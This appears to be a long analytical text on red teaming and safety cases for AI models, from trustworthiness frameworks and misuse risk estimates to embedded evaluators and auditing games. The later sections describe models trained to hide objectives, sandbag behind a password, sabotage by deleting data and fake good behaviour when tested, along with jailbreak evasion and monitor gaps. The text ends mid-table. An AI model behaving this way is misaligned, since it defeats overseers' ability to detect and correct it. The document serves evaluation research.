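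People can improve a common method together, whereas private methods may keep their faults for years. OpenAI's staff learned how badly their judge handled Claude's style of refusal because they ran it on Claude and read the transcripts. The institutes learned that small choices changed their scores because they tested the same model and compared notes. In both cases, however, the improvement came from people who looked for faults in the method and published what they found. A standard that nobody tests in this way would keep its faults and spread them to everyone who adopted it. Organisations can reduce that risk by setting a date for revising each standard and still running some of their own tests alongside the common ones.

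## From test results to a claim of trustworthiness

A system is trustworthy for a stated purpose if its properties justify relying on it for that purpose. The definition includes the purpose because a chatbot good enough to suggest recipes may be unfit to advise on drug doses. It should also include the conditions of use and the tolerable rate of failure. A system can be trustworthy before anyone has shown that it is, and one that passes every test can still fail its users. Red teaming supplies evidence about a system's properties, but someone still has to argue from that evidence that the system is trustworthy.

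### Relying on a system and trusting its maker

In her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, Baier wrote, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed their trust. On her account, trusting someone means depending on their goodwill and accepting that they could harm you.

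Trustworthiness as defined above concerns reliance, so we can ask whether a language model will keep refusing requests for nerve agents without settling whether it has goodwill. Baier's fuller sense of trust fits the people who make the model. If a model fails in a way its developer could not have foreseen, its users were wrong to rely on it. A developer that knew about the failure and hid it would have betrayed them. Most customers cannot test a model thoroughly, so besides relying on the model, they trust the developer's account of it.

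NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, divides trustworthiness into seven characteristics. The last column of the table rates how much adversarial testing can contribute to each, and these ratings are not NIST's.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Contribution of adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Meets the needs of its intended use and keeps doing so under given conditions | Some: finds inputs that cause failure, but doesn't measure ordinary performance |
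| Safe | Does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | Much for misuse, less for accidents and slow harms |
| Secure and resilient | Resists attack, and copes with or recovers from unexpected events | Much |
| Accountable and transparent | People can learn about the system, and someone answers for its results | Hardly any |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can understand how the system works and what its output means | Hardly any |
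| Privacy-enhanced | Protects people's identity and their control over information about them | Some: can extract private data, but can't show whether the company should have collected it |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Deals with discrimination and harmful bias | Some: finds biased replies, but differences between groups need large comparisons |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthiness. It says trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", although it accepts that all seven rarely apply in every setting. A hiring tool's excellent security result therefore cannot make up for its unfairness. The characteristics may also conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse. NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement. It is now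 revising the framework.

Transparency affects how much anyone can learn about a system's other characteristics. NIST points out that a transparent system may still be inaccurate or unfair, but that it is hard to find out whether an opaque one is.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a written argument from evidence to a claim of safety. Engineers have long written such arguments for safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends safety cases as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

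An argument for trustworthiness starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each can be supported with evidence. Suppose the broad claim is that a chatbot will not help a beginner make a toxic chemical. One supporting claim might be that beginners cannot get past its safeguards, and the evidence might be that ten experts tried for a week and failed. The argument must also include a reason to expect beginners to fail if experts did.

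Three kinds of doubt, which safety engineers call defeaters, could defeat this case. Someone may produce a counterexample, such as a beginner who gets a working recipe. The evidence may be wrong, perhaps because the judge overlooked a successful attack. Or the evidence may be correct but not support the claim, because beginners can copy a jailbreak from someone more skilled than the ten experts. A careful author lists these doubts and answers each one.

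More evidence does not always make a safety case stronger. Kaur distinguishes between how much one result should count and how much several should count together, and gives the example of a model that recognises it is being tested and adopts one policy of good behaviour for every test. All the results then depend on that policy, so ten clean results can't provide more information about the model's safety than the policy itself does. A safety case that cites them as ten separate reasons would overstate its support.

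### From red-team hours to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could use red-team results to estimate risk. The developer argues that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold T. It can't argue that its AI assistant lacks the ability to help people cause large-scale harm, because the assistant could do so without safeguards.

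The case concerns novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. The safeguards include refusal training, classifiers on inputs and outputs, identity checks, account bans and a bounty for reported jailbreaks. The developer also retrains the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks.

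Experts on the threat begin the evaluation by writing a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Red teamers then try to get useful answers from the assistant. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards). This produces a curve for each red teamer that relates hours of work to requests fulfilled.

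Constant bans would interrupt this test, so the developer measures the delay they cause separately. In the main test, it tells red teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A different team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, which determines how much time to add. The developer then combines the red teamers' curves and extrapolates from them to get one estimate of how much delay the safeguards cause.

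To turn delay into risk, Clymer and colleagues use the formula

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) describes how attackers vary in the time they will invest. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds. (In the paper's formula for the world without the assistant, the printed p(t) is the one for an unprotected assistant, apparently a misprint.)

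The red-team result enters through p(t). If a novice makes Q requests a day and needs r of them, the work takes r/Q days with an unprotected assistant. Safeguards add an evasion time E(r), so that

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where p_pre is the chance of success with the unprotected assistant and p_post the chance with the protected one. Attackers end up with the same chance of success as before, but they reach it later, and some will have given up by then.

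As an invented example, suppose there are ten attempts a year, and an attacker has no chance of success before getting 100 answers from the assistant and a 10% chance after that. An attacker who asks for five answers a day needs 20 days with an unprotected assistant. The red team finds that getting 100 answers past the safeguards takes 40 days longer.

| Situation | Days until success is possible | Attackers who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
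|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 120 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Unprotected assistant | 20 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Protected assistant | 60 | 10% | 0.10 |

The unprotected assistant adds 0.48 expected successes a year and the protected one adds 0.08. If the threshold is 0.1, the developer may release the protected assistant.

The developer has to update the estimate after release, because many more people can then look for jailbreaks. Its red team keeps searching for them, including on social media and black markets, and the developer promises to improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the forecast risk approaches the threshold. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden publication of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices still needed time to do the work, so a one-month response would be fast enough. The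 paper leaves open how to handle harms that need only a few requests or a few days, for which a month would be too slow.

### The weakest premise

The weakest premise in the case is that the experts' estimates about attackers are conservative. In the invented example, if 20% of attackers would persist for 60 days instead of 10%, the protected assistant would add 0.18 successes a year and fail the test, even though the red team's result would be the same. Nobody has a good sample of people who have tried to cause mass harm, so the experts can't easily check whether 10% or 20% is closer to the truth. Clymer and colleagues list only expert assessment as evidence for this premise.

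They call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They advise caution when a safety case is sensitive to the model's details. A developer could deliberately choose pessimistic numbers, but they warn that too much pessimism would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

Researchers can measure some of the other inputs. For example, the eight-week biology trial by Hong and colleagues estimated how often novices succeed with and without unprotected models, though only on harmless stand-in tasks and for one length of time. Each trial gives roughly one point on the curve for each group.

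The premise about the red team has better support. It is that individual red teamers are on average more competent than individual novices, have at least the same resources and have good reason to try hard. The developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them large sums for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company. But novices can use the work of someone better than the red team, so the case also needs the continuing search and the one-month deadline.

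The premise that the assistant will behave in use as it does in the evaluation is also weaker now. The paper defends it partly on the grounds that language models in 2025 did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Models now recognise tests more often, so a developer making the same argument today would need newer evidence. The paper's other reason still has some force, because a model that could fake good behaviour would also need a goal that led it to help novices cause mass harm.

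### Safety cases at OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI began to apply the idea to its own training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI writes that this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

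Safety cases had become a routine requirement by November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that researchers must link every job that runs a model as an agent to an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes three stages: research in sealed environments, use by employees, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. An internal advisory group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

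The September guidelines concern harm that a model might do during training, so the relevant evidence differs from that in the misuse example. A novice's patience hardly matters if the danger is that the model itself breaks out of its test environment. OpenAI says it has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside the training system, and their failure to get out would be evidence for a safety case about training.

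Only about six weeks after calling safety cases an aspiration, OpenAI was requiring one for each of these jobs. Many of the approved documents are probably closer to structured records than to the arguments engineers write for a nuclear plant. They may still be useful, because someone has to write down why a job is safe before it starts. But when a company says it has a safety case, readers need to know how demanding the approval was.

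### Arguing for one's own product

People who have to argue that their own product is safe may look for evidence that it is and stop when they have enough. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made this objection to safety cases in general. She wants engineers to try to show that a system is unsafe, because they are then more likely to notice evidence they would otherwise miss.

In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the fleet over the preceding years. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left roughly 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and had badly underestimated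 the danger of the kind of fire that destroyed the plane. Haddon-Cave recommended calling such documents "risk cases" to remind the people writing them to look for risks.

AI developers face similar pressures to conclude that a model is safe. A delayed release costs money, and the staff who write the safety argument may have worked on the model for months. A model that millions of people have used without a known disaster may also seem safe.

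The usual reply is that a safety case at least exposes its premises. Clymer and colleagues number their claims and list the evidence under each, so a reader can see that in several places the evidence is only expert assessment. A press release saying that a company red-teamed its model extensively gives a critic much less to examine. Haddon-Cave's review partly supports this reply, because investigators could go through the Nimrod safety case hazard by hazard and identify its errors, but they did so after the crash. For the premises to be useful before a release, someone with no stake in the answer has to read the case by then and be able to check the evidence.

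### Who may vouch for the result

Outside checking matters even more if regulators start to rely on safety cases. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, to require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass an agreed limit on capability. The proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits. OpenAI suggests basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It has published its models' scores but calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The public would therefore have to trust the company about both whether it needed safeguards yet and whether they were adequate.

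Outside assessors improve on this only if they are free to report bad news. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out conditions for independence, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. But an evaluator may depend on a company in other ways. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator (an outsider who works inside the company) and pays it directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

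Financial auditors have had the same problem. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. This reduced the conflict of interest but did not remove it, because the audited company still pays for the audit. No comparable law covers embedded evaluators of AI, and nonprofits that refuse company money need other funding. In Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, identifies money as the recurring problem.

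Assessors also depend on what employees will tell them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, evaluators can learn little from staff who think they may lose their jobs for talking.

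### Testers without an invitation

Some of the most independent testers have no agreement with the company whose model they test. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that these testers face unnecessary risks. A company's terms of service often forbid what red teamers have to do, so the company may suspend their accounts or sue them. Some companies give selected researchers special access, but then the company decides who gets to criticise it.

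Longpre and colleagues ask companies to offer a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company would commit not to sue people who test in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws. The technical one would protect those people's accounts from suspension.

Because any attacker could claim to be a researcher, Longpre and colleagues propose that universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers in advance, or that suspended users get a proper appeal. The legal promise would cover only people who had behaved responsibly, which a company or court could judge afterwards. Some conflict would remain, because account bans are also one of the safeguards in the misuse case above. A developer that weakens bans for everyone who claims to be testing would lose some of the delay that its safety case depends on.

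In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt AI safety and bias research from US copyright law's ban on circumventing digital locks. The Copyright Office had advised that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their platforms, which an exemption would not change. For now, uninvited testers depend largely on each company's own policy.

### What came of the promises of 2026

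Outside testers used to get a model shortly before its release, if at all. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, however much access they have to the finished model. The attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so no test of a final version could have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

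In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and was in early talks with several others.

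OpenAI had already held a small trial from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on company devices. The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

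The exercise shows that evaluators with inside access can find flaws the company has missed. It is much weaker evidence that the monitoring is now sound, because the evaluators examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and only OpenAI has vouched for the changes made since.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

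Apollo Research has the task closest to checking a safety case. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it proposes that outsiders should try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by the developer. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that it will assess at OpenAI:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
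- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Red teaming is most directly relevant to the claim about strong tests. To check the other claims, Apollo needs training data, records of internal use and the monitoring system, none of which a customer could obtain.

Apollo's terms for publication are better than those of the summer trial. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

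Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised. Critics quoted in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) agree. For example, if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to staff. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

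The criticism seems right about the pledge, since an ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without permission. The narrower access may still be enough to support some claims. An assessor who wants to know whether training rewarded subversion can learn a lot from the training data, but may need candid conversations to find problems the records leave out. Apollo's team of six has four months, so its full results were not yet available at the start of December.

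OpenAI links the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it, Anthropic and other large developers signed in late September. The accord encourages companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. It is voluntary, so a company could do very little under it and face no penalty. Tom's Guide notes that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns.

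Illinois's SB 315, now law, will require annual audits from 2028. A finding that a company followed its own safety framework would be useful, particularly from an auditor legally required to check, but it would not show that the framework was good enough.

### What a proof could add

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise specification for every input of a given kind, including inputs nobody has tried. This would avoid Dijkstra's problem that testing can't show the absence of bugs. It would also reduce the need to trust whoever vouches for the system, because other people could check the proof with software.

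Researchers have done this for small neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. It used 45 networks, each with 300 units and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. They proved that, within set ranges of the inputs, most of the networks would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. They also found an input on which one network broke a different rule, so the method can find flaws as well as rule them out.

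The same approach does not currently work for large language models in open settings. Each unit in Katz and colleagues' networks is either on or off, so 300 units have up to 2^300 combinations. The software can rule out most of these in groups, but in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the number of units, and language models have far more units.

The harder problem is writing the specification, and faster computers would not solve it. "Never report clear of conflict when an aircraft is straight ahead" is easy to express in numbers, but "Never help anyone make a weapon" is not, because the same paragraph of chemistry may help a student or a poisoner, and no formula determines which one is reading it.

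Proofs can still establish narrower facts about language models. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues described a filter for attacks that append a string of nonsense to a harmful request. The filter deletes tokens (words or pieces of words) from the end one at a time, checks each shortened version, and blocks the request if any version looks harmful. If the attacker added no more tokens than the filter deletes, one of the versions must be the original request, so the filter is at least as likely to catch it as it would have been without the nonsense. This guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewords the request, and it does not help if the filter would have missed the original request anyway.

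Ordinary software around a model is also easier to verify. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. The core has about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took around 20 person-years. A similar proof could cover the part of a test environment that blocks internet traffic, and would be stronger evidence than a week in which no model escaped the environment. The proof would not help if someone connected the environment to the internet by mistake, unless it also covered how people set up the environment.

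David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They would combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI system meets the specification in that model. For a system that controls a chemical plant, engineers already have good equations for much of what could happen, but nobody has equations that predict what people will do after reading a chatbot's answers. Even for the plant, someone would have to test whether the equations describe the real pipes and valves.

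## Research that would make adversarial testing more reliable

Proofs still cover only narrow facts about language models, so most claims about their safety will continue to depend on tests. Researchers are trying to make those tests more informative by measuring how often testers miss a flaw, forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test, automating the attacks, and examining what happens inside the model.

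### Testing the testers

When a red team finds nothing, readers need to know how often it would have found a flaw if one existed. Researchers can measure this by building some models with known flaws, mixing them with clean ones, and asking testers who don't know which is which to sort them. They call this exercise an auditing game and the flawed models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

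Suppose a team examines 20 flawed models and 20 clean ones, and flags 15 of the flawed models and two of the clean ones. It misses 25% of the flawed models and clears 90% of the clean ones. If the team then finds nothing in a new model, the likelihood ratio is 0.25/0.90, so the odds of a flaw fall by a factor of 3.6. A 50% chance of a flaw, for example, would fall to 22%. If the team flagged the model instead, the odds would rise by a factor of 7.5 (0.75/0.10). With only 40 models, however, the 95% interval for the factor of 3.6 runs from about 1.7 to 7.8. Examining 400 models and finding the same rates would narrow the interval to between 2.8 and 4.6.

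In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the auditing game that later ones imitate. They had trained a model to give answers that a reward model (a program that scores answers during training) would overrate, and to conceal this objective when asked. Four teams investigated the model, and three found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. This result supports giving testers wider access, but only weakly, because the one team without it may also have been less skilled or less lucky.

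Auditing games with human teams are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again and expert auditors are scarce. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can play instead. One agent solved the Marks game in 13% of runs, but it tended to get stuck on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%, though the result may be inflated because Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent. A second agent, built for red teaming, found seven of ten planted behaviours. Because only ten behaviours were tested, the 95% interval for its detection rate is wide, from 35% to 93%. A person also still had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

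Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An investigator agent (Claude Haiku 4.5) examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat access, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a second model write varied openings for the model under test to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Every model in the set has a planted behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model.

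*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which testers tried to identify which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. A red team had made two of the models underperform on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, but the red team had given them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to arouse suspicion. After 160 person-hours, the testers had correctly flagged one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three others, so a flag in this game was no evidence of sandbagging. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

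Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct answer to a test question restored both models' full ability. The training sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming. Testers who only want to know what a model can do may not need that proof. But the training might work less well on a model that underperformed for its own reasons than on one locked with a simple password.

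The most encouraging game tested Anthropic's pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher then had two hours to study the results and identified all five models correctly.

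Catching three out of three saboteurs shows, at 95% confidence, only that the audit would catch more than 37% of similar ones. These saboteurs had also not learned to hide. On its own, the automated agent surfaced only one. Its summaries of individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage, but its overall report left out the clearest examples for the other two. Their average scores also looked no worse than those of the benign models, which misbehaved erratically too. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

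In a stronger test, people outside the red team would build dozens of models, some flawed and some clean. Some would be trained to conceal their flaws, and some would be made by methods the testers had never seen. The testers would commit to a verdict on each model. If they correctly cleared 95% of the clean models, they would also have to catch about 90% of the flawed ones before finding nothing could lower the estimated odds of a flaw tenfold. None of these games comes close to establishing such a rate for flaws that a model has been trained to conceal.

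### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Software engineers tried something similar in the early 1970s, when Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting bugs in a program to estimate how many real ones remained. If testers find 15 of 20 planted bugs and also six real ones, they have presumably found three quarters of the real bugs, so there should be eight real bugs in all. But the estimate is too low if real bugs are harder to find than planted ones. The same problem affects auditing games, and there is now direct evidence that the way researchers plant a flaw changes how easily others can find it.

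Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 random web texts through such models and the originals, and averaged the differences in internal activity over the first few words. These differences revealed the planted behaviour even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, they translated into words such as "culinary". An AI agent given this information identified the general subject of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times better. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, but sometimes weakened the planted behaviour too. A flaw that arose during ordinary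 training might leave no such trace.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirks still differed greatly in how easily they could be read from inside the model, and no method consistently produced the most readable ones. One method worked the quirk into the model's original training data instead of adding it afterwards, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise. This often made the quirk harder to find. Copying a quirk into a new model by training on another model's answers usually hid it even better.

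Planting a flaw by fine-tuning can also make it harder to find, because the fine-tuning may damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, reviewed 11 earlier projects and found that none had fully reported whether its models could still hold a normal conversation. They then retrained 80 released models with a gentler method that kept the same hidden rule. One common tool for reading internal activity recovered the rule better in models that regained more of their general ability. They recommend checking that an altered model shows the planted behaviour and also keeps its knowledge, conversational skill and normal style of reasoning.

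A detection rate measured on planted flaws may be too high or too low for natural ones. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of training and 22.2% for the hardest, even though both types planted the same 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues note that nobody knows which type best resembles a future frontier model. Until this is known, a red team should report its detection rate for each type of training, and the lowest rate is the safest to rely on.

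Failures that nobody planted could provide a further check. For example, OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, and a team that had never seen it could try to distinguish it from the versions before and after. Anthropic says its red-teaming agent also found such unplanted behaviours in Claude Opus 4. These findings show that the agent can detect more than artificial flaws, but researchers can't calculate a detection rate from them without knowing what it missed.

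### Forecasting failures too rare to test

Even an excellent team may never see a failure that happens once in a million conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict such failures from small tests in which none occurred. Two prompts that the model refused may have very different probabilities of producing the harmful answer, and the method uses these differences. A tester can estimate a prompt's probability by sending it many times, or calculate the probability of a particular answer from the model's probabilities for each word.

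The forecast concerns the most dangerous prompts. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, the highest values in a large sample usually follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect the one called Gumbel. In that case the highest scores lie close to a straight line,

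ln(1/n) = aψ + b

where ψ is the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

As an invented example, suppose we rank 1,000 test prompts by their probability of working. The top 1% begins at one in a million (10⁻⁶) and the top 0.1% at one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), so the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the group becomes ten times rarer. If that pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts should work about 0.2% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%, or once in 60 tries. A test that sent each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly find nothing. But if users sent 100,000 prompts after release, one of them would probably work at that higher rate, and its author could keep trying it.

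Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each, forecast from as few as 100, and compared the forecasts with samples of up to 90,000. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Forecasts that are too low make a model look safer than it is, and the simpler method produced them 72% of the time, against 34% for the new method.

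Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic check, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale word. Their predictions of whether any prompt would succeed on more than half its tries were correct 75% of the time.

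The extrapolation assumes that prompts after release come from the same source as those in the test. Attackers who adapt to the model break that assumption, as do ordinary users who find new uses for it. The straight line also works only if danger rises smoothly from bad prompts to worse ones. If one phrasing in a million switches off the safeguards completely while similar phrasings do nothing, the ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 prompts would contain no hint of it. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while a popular system may receive billions of prompts a day. They expect the method to work at that scale, but checking this would be very expensive.

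A red team could already use such forecasts to decide where to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues compared two models for writing attacks, one cheap and one better but more expensive, and forecast which would find the more dangerous prompt for the same money. The forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that did better more often. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

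To show that forecasts of failure rates can support a release decision, a developer would have to publish them before release and compare them with what its monitoring finds afterwards. Each forecast would need a margin of error, which the method does not yet provide. If the developer gave 90% intervals for many kinds of failure, about nine in ten of the observed rates should fall inside them. This test would be fairer for forecasts about ordinary use than for those about skilled attackers, who may avoid detection.

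### Automated attackers

Automated red teaming addresses the shortage of skilled testers and the difficulty of repeating their work. Srivastava and colleagues, in their review of the field, describe ASTRAL, a program that writes new test prompts to fill gaps in coverage. It found substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed collections of prompts did. Their review also cites lessons from red teaming 100 AI products, where automation widened coverage but people remained indispensable.

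An automated system may test many behaviors and still look for the wrong ones. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator the results of Petri, an auditing program from Anthropic that expands short instructions into long conversations. They used Petri's 106 standard instructions, many of which concern opportunities for sabotage. The investigator then identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without Petri. But it identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Overall, its success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. Investigators who read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the others, and many pursued ideas from them, such as self-preservation.

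Some tools produce invalid evidence. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%. Jones and colleagues warn that a program that searches hard for failures may also find some that are too rare to occur in actual use.

An automated attacker can also get different results each time it runs. Most studies of AI hacking run each model one to ten times, according to *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher. Erdem had four models attack the same deliberately vulnerable server 100 times each. The target was ordinary software, so the results measure only the attacker's inconsistency. If the target were a language model, its own randomness would add to the variation.

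| Attacking model | Runs that broke into all three services | Distinct strategies in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 |
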